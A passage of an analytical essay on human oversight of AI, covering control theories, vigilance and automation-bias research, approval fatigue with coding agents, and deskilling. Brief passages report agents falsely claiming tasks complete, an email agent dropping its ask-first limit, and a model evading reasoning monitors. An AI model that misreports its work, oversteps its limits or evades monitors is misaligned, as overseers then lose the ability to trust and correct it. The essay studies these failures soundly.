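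According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), Veluwenkamp disagrees, arguing that the system must track reasons that count in favour of an action, not whatever happens to move the person in charge. But he sees a problem with his view, because some good reasons apply to everyone. If a weapon spares children because anyone ought to, we can't tell from this whose control it is under. Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons belong to roles. A professor has reasons to make time for her students that other people don't have, so an assistant that responds to those reasons is responding to hers.

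Another objection to the framework, raised in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, is that human reasons often do not settle what the system should do. Suppose housing software must offer one flat to one of two families. One has waited four years, and the other has a child with asthma in a damp room. A thoughtful official might choose either family, and the reasons on each side may be too different in kind to be added together. The software will still choose one, perhaps because of a decimal place in a score or the order in which it read the files. On a natural reading, it satisfies tracking because it would change its answer if the facts changed enough to clearly favour the other family, but no human reason explains the choice it made.

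A single case like this may not matter much, since the official would also have had to pick somebody. Over ten thousand cases, though, whatever breaks the ties becomes a housing policy that nobody adopted. It might favour families whose names come early in the alphabet, or those with typed forms. An organisation can deal with this by openly choosing a tie-break, such as a lottery, or by sending close cases to a person. The second option gives the caseworker useful work even if the software is more accurate than she is, because these cases have no right answer. But the software has to recognise close cases, which it may do badly. The objection therefore shows that a system can track every relevant reason and still leave many of its decisions to something other than human reasons, but it does not refute tracking as a necessary condition.

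### Power, timing and causal role

Tracking and tracing apply to whole systems, so they are not much help to an employer who wants to know whether a particular supervisor can do her job. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) address this directly in *On the quest for effectiveness in human oversight*. They assume that the point of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

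- She has enough causal power over the system and its effects.
- She has epistemic access, meaning suitable knowledge of the relevant parts of the situation.
- She has self-control, so that she can decide what to do and carry it out.
- She has intentions that fit the role.

They argue that the first three amount to moral responsibility. Premise 3 omits the fourth, which it should probably include. A caseworker may be alert, expert and free to override the software, but if her main aim is to clear her queue, she won't reduce the risk to claimants much.

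Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that people use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. They define control as operational measures taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to management and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair the damage or create incentives to do better. For example, a spending cap on an agent is control, while a monthly review of its purchases is oversight. This is narrower than the usual meaning of oversight, and the boundary can shift. They give the example of an inspector at the end of an automated production line, whom we can describe either as part of the line's control or as someone overseeing it from outside. But the distinction helps catch the common overstatement that reviewing decisions afterwards amounts to controlling them. An office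 that checks a sample of last month's refusals did not control those decisions, though its oversight may improve next month's.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, March 2026) proposes classifying human control by the human's causal role instead of by the picture of a loop, though it keeps the familiar terms. A human in the loop has a constitutive role, because every decision must pass through her, while a human on the loop has a corrective role, because she can change what happens by default. The old ten-level scale treats the move from the first role to the second, from approval at level 5 to veto at level 6, as one more small step.

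The three accounts classify the three people quite differently:

| | Button-presser | Uninformed supervisor | Absent designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterz and colleagues: effective overseer? | No. He has power over each shot but knows nothing about it | No. She has power, self-control and good intentions, but no knowledge | No, once the weapon is running, because he can't affect it |
| Manheim and Homewood: control or oversight? | A "veneer" of oversight on an automated process | Neither, since she can't detect a failure | Control, if his limits cover every relevant situation |
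| Baum and Laux: causal role? | In the loop: nothing fires without him | On the loop: it fires unless she stops it | Neither, unless he comes back to revise the limits |

The button-presser has the largest causal role of the three, since every shot depends on him. Baum and Laux don't think this makes him a good overseer. Their categories describe a person's causal role, and they treat whether that person is prepared and able to intervene effectively as a separate question.

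Baum and Laux also consider a person who watches and deliberately does nothing. If the decision needs her signature, she plays a causal role in it, however routine signing has become. Otherwise her watching makes no causal difference to that decision, but it is still valuable if she would have stopped a bad one. The best defence of babysitting is that a supervisor who never intervenes may be in full control, because control depends partly on what she would have done. However, a supervisor who has fallen asleep leaves the same record. To tell the two apart, an organisation must look at how the supervisor responds to errors, and if the system rarely makes any, it may have to introduce some deliberately.

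### The designer who went home

On all these accounts, neither the uninformed supervisor nor the button-presser is personally in control, but the accounts differ on whether the designer is. If the designer can be in control from home, an organisation might do without live supervision, and the babysitter worry would matter much less.

His best examples are machines that are too fast to supervise. Manheim and Homewood mention fuel injector pumps, which engineers control by setting limits beforehand because no human could react in time. Baum and Laux describe a similar case, a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver can't usefully intervene, but somebody can set how sensitive the brakes are and adjust them later. Nobody thinks these machines are out of control, and having a person watch the fuel pump would not improve it.

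Limits can also apply to the surroundings instead of the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving vehicle that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control if planners give it a separate lane. In the welfare office, the designer could let the software grant claims but never refuse them, and cap what it may pay without a human decision. The software then can't wrongly refuse a claim, even when no one is supervising it. The office will overpay some people, but it can estimate in advance how much that could cost. Having a tired caseworker approve four hundred files provides no comparable guarantee.

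According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Roorda argues that an autonomous weapon can remain under human control even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. He says commanders who follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons will use an autonomous weapon only where it can be expected to do what they intend. If they use it elsewhere, its behaviour can still be traced to a decision they are to blame for. Peter Asaro and others reply that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

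Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, because a person can control an outcome without being near it in space or time. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough. Before launching such a weapon, a general would have to consider whether civilians may be nearby, whether the software can comply with the law there, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and whether her staff could switch it off in time. An official procedure can require her to assess all this even if she isn't able to, so she may approve limits she doesn't understand, much as a caseworker may approve a claim she hasn't read.

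Some requirements are also hard to express as preset limits. A designer can tell a weapon to stay inside a square of sea for thirty minutes, but can't so easily tell it to avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. As Article 36 points out, nobody can say exactly when harm becomes excessive, and each case calls for a moral judgment. Manheim and Homewood similarly argue that preset limits are sufficient without human oversight only if the designers have formalised all the relevant systems and scenarios in which the limits must apply. This is routine for a fuel pump, but they think it is impossible with present methods for a system with a wide range of possible actions in a changing environment.

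Asaro's requirement therefore seems too strong as a general rule, since extending it beyond weapons would forbid the emergency brake. A more reasonable test is whether the worst thing the system could do within its limits is acceptable, and whether something other than the system's own compliance enforces those limits. The grant-only software could pass. Summer Yue's email agent would fail the second part because its limit was only an instruction to ask before acting, which the agent lost. A weapon in a city would fail the first part because even a small permitted area may contain a school. The test also needs repeating when circumstances change, which a designer who has permanently left cannot do.

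### Setting the terms for an agent

Baum and colleagues published a proposal in September 2026 that would bring the designer back at intervals. Their example is a professor whose AI agent handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour, answering routine messages, arranging meetings and declining requests. If she approves each action, she might as well not have an agent, but if she only checks the totals now and then, she will miss much of what she cares about. They conclude that oversight that reacts to an agent's actions reaches a structural limit here, and that she should add what they call anticipatory oversight.

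The professor first writes a "normative agenda" that states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values and commitments it should weigh, and when it must stop and ask her. The agent works within this agenda. Afterwards she inspects what it did, revises the agenda, and repeats the cycle. Baum and Laux also use the ability to revise earlier choices to separate anticipatory involvement from ordinary design. They classify a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as ordinary design.

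Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal and distal reasons is a reason to inspect patterns as well as single actions. Proximal reasons bear on the action at hand, such as the fact that Tuesday at three is already taken. Distal reasons are plans, values and commitments that apply over a longer period. The professor's agent might have a good proximal reason for declining each meeting, yet by Friday most of the people it has turned away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. She is committed to supervising them and would object if she saw the pattern, but no single refusal reveals it, so someone reviewing the refusals one by one could easily approve them all.

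The proposal is technically demanding. The agenda must preserve reasons and exceptions, not reduce them to a list of rules. The records must let the professor compare the agent's conduct with the agenda, and Baum and colleagues say a million justifications that no human can read would not be enough. Her revisions must reach the agent quickly and reliably. The agent's training, built-in restrictions, or external barriers must also enforce the agenda.

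Baum and colleagues consider the objection that all this may create an illusion of control. An organisation could produce an agenda, an inspection schedule and a file of revisions without affecting anything the agent does. They concede that their framework can't prevent this, though they think it makes the pretence easier to identify. To identify it, the professor still has to read the records attentively, week after week, and Baum and colleagues leave open the empirical question of how much an inspector can read before her vigilance fails. They also cite tests in which agents reported that a task was complete when the state of the system showed that it wasn't. An inspection based on the agent's own account would miss these failures, so the records have to come from another source.

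The proposal is philosophical and concerns a single person in charge of one or more agents. The paper reports no trial of it. It argues that the record of deployed agents suggests current systems don't meet the requirements in any demanding sense. It also argues that if anticipatory oversight is necessary for high-risk agents and nobody can yet provide it, organisations should put off deploying those agents until somebody can.

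## Whether a supervisor can keep paying attention

According to premise 4, approving claims all day will reduce the attention the welfare caseworker needs to catch a mistaken claim. She may tire of watching, stop watching because the software is usually right, or look at the file and follow the software anyway. Psychologists name these problems separately and test them in separate experiments, and an office that fixes one may still have the others.

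### The clock test

The oldest evidence, on tiredness, comes from experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948. The Royal Air Force had asked him to study why radar operators missed signals on long watches. For two hours, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular jumps, and they had to report the occasional jump that was twice as long. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have reproduced it many times with other displays and with sounds.

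The decrement alone gives the premise only modest support. A loss of 10 per cent would still leave a good watcher catching most signals. Watching the clock was also very dull, and Mackworth found that a telephone call could restore performance. The caseworker reads varied files, mostly at her own pace. If tiredness were her only problem, the office could give her regular breaks.

### When the machine usually copes

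In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported an experiment in which participants worked at a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and dealt with faults, and they were supposed to notice when that system failed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures. This is automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less because it usually works.

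Participants detected failures very efficiently when they had only the gauges to watch, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. If boredom were the cause of missed failures, they should have found this condition harder. Instead, when they had other work, they seem to have moved their attention from the gauges to the tasks that needed it more. This is a problem for the welfare office, because an employer who buys software to save labour will probably give the caseworker other things to do while she supervises it.

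Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied how people respond to a machine's advice in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Participants did a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Those without it did better on the monitoring task than those with it.

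Those who had the computer made two kinds of error. In errors of omission, they missed an event because the computer did not alert them. In errors of commission, they followed the computer's recommendation even though it contradicted their training and other instruments, which were in view and always correct. The caseworker makes an error of omission if she overlooks the payslip that belongs to the claimant's brother because the software didn't flag it. She makes an error of commission if the software recommends refusal because a payslip is missing, and she refuses the claim even though the payslip is in front of her.

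The second kind is the most worrying form of automation bias, because the supervisor already has the information she needs. It also shows that putting better evidence on her screen may not be enough.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found that both complacency and automation bias appear in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the two are overlapping effects of automation, with attention central to both. They also found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for the operator's attention, which agrees with the 1993 result.

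This supports premise 4 much better than the clock test does. An office that responds to a missed error with a memo telling caseworkers to be careful is using a method that has mostly failed. The review doesn't show that every method fails. A caseworker with one task and a light caseload is also not in the situation where complacency is strongest, but few employers automate a job to give workers less to do.

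### Four hours with four drones

Missy Cummings's remark about babysitting accompanied an experiment that fits this picture less well. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a master's thesis that Cummings supervised, describes the experiment. Thirty-nine people came in groups of three to a mock control room, and software failures spoiled the data of nine. For four hours, each person supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones, while an automated planner did most of the work. Hart deliberately made the mission dull by including only four targets and running the vehicles at a tenth of the speed used in an earlier study. The participants had snacks, magazines, their phones, a second screen with internet access, and each other's company.

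Participants didn't stay at their screens, even though they knew a camera was filming them. On average, they gave the simulation their full attention for 34 per cent of the time, watched it while doing something else for 22 per cent, and were distracted for the other 44 per cent. The share of time they were fully attentive also fell from hour to hour.

MIT News reported that the simulation needed human input 5 per cent of the time and that people kept themselves busy for 11 per cent. But Hart found that required tasks took up only 1.87 per cent of the mission on average. The 5 per cent was the total activity she had expected from the least busy group. Participants were active for 11.4 per cent of the time, so they invented about five times as much work as the mission required. People who did more of this extra work scored better at finding and destroying targets, but they interfered with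 the automation's tracking.

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reports that the best operator spent most of the session attending to the simulation. The second-best was distracted for almost a third of it but scored only 1 per cent lower. He switched back and forth periodically and paid just enough attention to help the automation when necessary. Four of the five top performers were distracted more than a third of the time.

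A supervisor can do the job well without watching constantly, so a phone on the desk is not enough evidence that the supervisor has lost control. But these were five people picked out of thirty because they did well, so the result may not support much more than that.

 Across all thirty, fuller attention did predict better performance.

The simulation also alerted its operators when they were needed. A button blinked when the planner had a new schedule, and a window opened when a weapon needed approval, so an operator reading a magazine could look up and respond. The welfare office's software gives no such alert when it counts the rent twice. The experiment therefore weakens the premise for systems that reliably signal when they need help, but not for silent errors.

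### Between one error and the next

Silent errors become harder to catch as they become rarer. Suppose the caseworker handles 400 claims a day, and every wrong decision looks odd to her, but so does one correct decision in twenty.

| Software accuracy | Correct decisions between errors, on average | Errors per day | Chance that an odd-looking decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 20 | 51% |
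| 99% | 99 | 4 | 17% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.4 | 2% |

Some gaps between errors will be much longer than average. If errors occur at random, about one gap in twenty at 99.9 per cent accuracy will be longer than 3,000 claims, which is more than seven working days without a mistake to find.

The last column matters even if the caseworker never gets bored. With the 95 per cent software, her suspicions are right half the time, which gives her a reason to keep investigating odd files. With the 99.9 per cent software, she investigates about fifty odd files that turn out to be fine for each one that is wrong, so she will learn, almost correctly, that odd files are fine.

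*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) suggests that attention can fade after very little success. In the experiment, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the automatic checks, with a comment pointing out the fault. In the last two it had a silent defect that passed the checks, although the instructions had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

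Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They fixed 12 of 24 when the defect came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, though the difference remained after adjusting for difficulty. Overall, people did no better on silent defects after encountering a visible failure than before it. If the result holds up, a visible failure makes a supervisor more attentive only until about the next correct answer.

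Participants mostly did not know they had missed anything. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79 per cent of the failed tasks. Better programmers caught more, but people with more experience using agents did not.

A manager would not have spotted the careful participants by looking for activity, either. Participants spent 62 per cent of the time not typing in tasks where they fixed the defect, against 43 per cent in tasks where they missed it. Presumably they were reading or thinking. Participants sometimes failed despite paying attention, because they found evidence of the defect and misread it.

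### Approving an agent

Many coding agents ask for approval before they run a command or change a file, so their users get dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, discuss "approval fatigue", in which repeated requests lead users to stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. This rate alone proves little about their attention, since most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents, so they are paying attention to at least some of its output.

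In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the humans doing badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a deleted database would not have hurt them. People may be more careful with their own projects, but they would have to be several times more careful before anyone should rely on them.

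Fatigue explains only part of the result. The testers blocked about 5 per cent of dangerous commands after fifty or more requests, but even early in a session, while they were still fresh, they blocked only about 17 per cent. Perhaps they never thought of the requests as something to read.

The testers would not have been much use behind the automated check either. It missed 116 commands, and they caught six of those.

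*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about their own work with agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An action such as reading a file of passwords may leave no trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code would not reveal it. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved without close review more often than those who didn't. Knowing about the danger evidently doesn't guarantee care, though the difference may arise because heavy users hear about more incidents and also approve more requests.

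Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue, or pressure to deliver rather than from trust.

Other users turn off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed all actions without being asked, because the alternative was hundreds of requests per session. In 31 of the 105, the request displayed a command but not what it would do to the files, so reading it more carefully would have helped little.

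The evidence on interruptions is more favourable to supervisors. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code use in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic argues that experienced users have switched from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead describes them as giving the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

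Anthropic's interpretation is plausible, but an interruption shows only that the user noticed something. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent), which are things a user can see from the screen.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns and pushed back after about 46 per cent of prompts. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote all the code, yet that code introduced security vulnerabilities at 3.8 times the rate of code written by humans alone. These users supervised actively, but their objections didn't keep the vulnerabilities out.

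### Looking less on purpose

There is a good objection to counting a missed error as a failure by the supervisor, as nearly all this evidence does. Checking takes time, and a sensible person checks a reliable system less than an unreliable one. Suppose the caseworker needs ten minutes to check a claim properly and always finds any error. With the 95 per cent software, she finds one error for every 200 minutes of checking. With the 99.9 per cent software, finding one takes about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks. She could probably help claimants more by spending those weeks answering the telephone.

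Some people deliberately check less. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, several of whom checked less when the stakes were low or time was short. One said that once they knew the system was doing a good job, they could "offload this." Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped evaluating what they accepted. One interviewee started evaluating again only when the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

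The objection succeeds against the word "complacency", which implies that the supervisor is at fault. It does much less to weaken the premise that her attention declines, which can be true even if she is not to blame. If the caseworker is right to check one claim in fifty, she still has no influence over the other forty-nine, and the office cannot defend her inattention as efficient while telling claimants that she reviews every decision.

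Her choice is also rational only while the software stays as reliable as she thinks it is. A rule change might halve its accuracy for self-employed claimants, and she would be unlikely to notice if she had stopped looking at their files. Carefully examining a random sample of claims would protect her better than skimming all of them.

Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, developers may train systems to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make supervision even harder. They present this as a possible feedback loop, not one that anyone has measured. They also respond to the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that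 its user has to authorise while a long plan is under way. The experienced users' interruptions suggest that some adaptation is happening, but don't show whether people are adapting to the errors that matter.

### Good, but not good enough

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues (2019) limit the premise in another way. They use "the control problem" to mean the tendency of people supervising a reliable system to become complacent, rely on it too much, or lose confidence in their own judgement. They argue that, special circumstances aside, organisations shouldn't use algorithmic tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than humans at the task. The danger is greatest with systems of middling quality, because a poor system makes so many mistakes that its supervisor stays alert, and an excellent one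 makes so few that her inattention does little harm.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Software that is 80 per cent accurate makes 200 errors in 1,000 claims. If these keep the caseworker alert and she catches 90 per cent of them, 20 get through. The office then upgrades to 95 per cent accuracy, which leaves 50 errors. If she relaxes and catches 40 per cent, 30 get through, so claimants are worse off with the better software. At 99.9 per cent there is only one error, so at most one gets through. A self-driving car that is reliable enough to bore its driver but still needs supervision is like the 95 per cent software. The test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was an example.

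For software at the top of this range, Zerilli and colleagues' argument removes much of the practical worry, but it doesn't give the caseworker back her control. She still isn't paying attention, though that matters less, and the office could reasonably stop claiming that she is a safeguard. The argument doesn't apply to systems whose rare errors are disastrous. An agent that acts correctly 999 times in 1,000 but deletes a hospital's records the other time still needs something to stop it.

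A system that is highly reliable on average can also be only moderately reliable for some cases. The welfare office's software might be 99.9 per cent accurate for claimants with one employer and 90 per cent accurate for people with three part-time jobs. If most claimants have one employer, the caseworker will see almost nothing but correct decisions, and she'll learn to pay little attention even to the files where errors are more common.

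## Whether a supervisor can understand the system and keep the skill to judge it

Suppose the caseworker does stop at a file from someone with three part-time jobs and reads it properly. Her attention helps only if she can tell whether the software got the claim wrong. For that she has to understand something about the software and know how to decide a claim herself. According to Premise 4, automation will damage both. The software may be opaque, meaning that she can't tell why it produced an output. There may also be deskilling, meaning that she loses an ability, or never acquires it, because a machine now does the work.

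### Secrecy, training and complexity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three reasons people call software a "black box". A company may keep its method secret to protect its business or to stop people gaming it. The person looking at the system may not be trained to read code. Or the system may be too complex for anyone to follow, including the people who built it.

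The welfare office can use its contract with the supplier to deal with secrecy, and it can train the caseworker or hire someone who reads code. Complexity is harder to fix. In machine learning, programmers write a procedure for learning from examples, and the program then sets its own numerical weights, perhaps millions of them. In one of Burrell's examples, a neural network recognises handwritten digits. A person might explain that an 8 has two closed loops, but the network doesn't divide the job into loops and strokes. A reader would learn almost nothing from a complete printout of its weights.

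Agents make a supervisor's job harder. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent may combine several models that plan, act and evaluate, and that some of these components can change or disappear. A supervisor may have no practical way to find out even why the agent chose one tool over another.

### How much she has to understand

Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), argue that no single human can understand a whole system of sensors, data and software, let alone intervene in it meaningfully. This may be true, but their own example suggests that a supervisor can judge a system without understanding all of it. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, an officer in the Soviet air defence forces, received warnings of an American nuclear attack and correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. He did not need to understand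 every sensor to do this. He knew the system had limits, and by his own later account he doubted that a real attack would begin with only five missiles.

Requiring a supervisor to understand how a system works is generally too high a standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it worked, and they used it sensibly because they knew what it did and whom it harmed.

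For the caseworker, the equivalent is knowing when the software tends to fail. Suppose the software is 99.9 per cent accurate for claimants with one employer and 90 per cent accurate for people with three part-time jobs, while she would be right 80 per cent of the time on both. By the earlier formula, she has to be about 250 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one for her overrides to help on the simple files, but only 2.25 times as likely on the complicated ones. If her actual ratio is 6, she should accept the software's answers on simple files and overrule it on complicated ones when she sees fit. She doesn't need to know anything about its weights to do this, as long as somebody has counted its mistakes by type of claimant.

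The counts can go out of date, and she can't use them to identify which of the complicated files is wrong. To do that, she needs the reasons for the particular answer or enough skill to reach her own.

### When an explanation helps

Experiments on whether software's explanations help a supervisor reject its wrong answers have had mostly discouraging results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved people's results, but its explanations didn't improve them further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

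Fuller explanations might not have helped. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. They showed some participants exactly how the formula worked, so none of Burrell's kinds of opacity was present. These participants were worse at noticing when the formula made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information in front of them.

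Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) report a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Their participants solved mazes with an AI that sometimes recommended the wrong exit. When the mazes were hard, highlighting the AI's route led people to accept fewer wrong answers, because following a highlighted line is much easier than solving a hard maze. The highlighting made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve about as quickly as they could check the AI's route.

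An explanation seems to help, then, when it makes the answer easier to check. If the welfare software shows "income above the limit, from the payslip dated 3 March", the caseworker can open the payslip and see whose name is on it. If it shows a risk score of 0.83 and lists postcode and length of tenancy as the main factors, she learns something about the software but has nothing to look up, though the explanation may still reassure her.

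People also judge whether an answer is right by how it is presented. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users of generative AI took fluent prose, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy, and in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The notes that some AI models write as they reason have also become a weaker check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating information and can sometimes evade monitors that read its reasoning, mostly in tests that push it to do so.

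### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

If the software can't give the caseworker reasons she can check, she has to rely on her own skill. Bainbridge expected skill to fade without practice. In 2013, after decades of automation in airline cockpits, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that continuous use of automatic flight systems could reduce pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly when something goes wrong.

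The following year Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and colleagues published *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft reasonably well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step, and recognising instrument failures.

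This result is mixed for pilots but bad for supervisors, because the skills that lasted were mostly those of the hands and eyes, while the weaker ones are those a person needs to notice that an automatic system has gone wrong. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on the thinking tasks. Staying mentally engaged may help a supervisor keep her skills, or some pilots may just be more attentive than others. The study was small and didn't follow the same pilots over the years.

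### Doctors with and without AI

Scientific American cites a survey of US health workers in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for a loss of skill among doctors at four Polish clinics. The clinics had begun using software that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. They then switched it on or off at random according to the date. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after,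 a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study is observational, and the software wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which has the opposite effect. The fall remained after an adjustment for sex and age group, but the records didn't give the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases, and no adjustment can make up for that. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the result as an early signal and reports finding no other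 direct evidence of deskilling.

Even if the software caused the whole fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because the doctors may still have had the skill but used it less. They had almost 28 years' experience on average and probably didn't forget in three months what a polyp looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they had to work without the software.

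A Norwegian trial gives this reading some support. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian team counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so the rates below aren't comparable between countries.

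| Share of examinations with a finding | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, once exposed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no sign that the less experienced doctors ended up better or worse than they began, and no significant change in the experienced ones. They suggest that the studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any effect may have worn off. But the trial was a limited test of deskilling. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the seven less experienced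 doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The other four may have improved through practice, which could hide some deskilling.

A loss of skill that ends once the software is removed is good news for a hospital that has to switch it off. It is less reassuring for a supervisor, because she works with the software every day, as the Polish doctors did. In both countries, the doctors still did colonoscopies themselves, and the software only marked the screen. The caseworker no longer decides claims at all, so these studies may understate how much skill she will lose.

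### Learning with an assistant

Experiments on learners give stronger evidence about cause but cover much shorter periods. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn a Python library that was new to all of them and randomly chose who could use an AI assistant. According to InfoQ (2026), the participants were 52 mostly junior engineers, who completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz.

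According to *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, a summary of the trial, the group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 per cent. The AI group therefore scored about a quarter lower, a gap of 17 percentage points that press reports often misstate as "17 per cent lower". The AI group also finished around two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

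Shen and Tamkin found losses in understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, all of which a person needs to supervise a coding agent. They work at Anthropic, which sells such an agent and so had no obvious commercial interest in this result.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. But participants chose their own approach, and those who asked conceptual questions may have been more motivated or skilled to begin with. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports that the group without AI ran into more errors, which apparently helped them learn.

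*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports something similar with logic puzzles. People asked for AI help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. This comparison has the same weakness, because people who find a puzzle hard are also more likely to ask.

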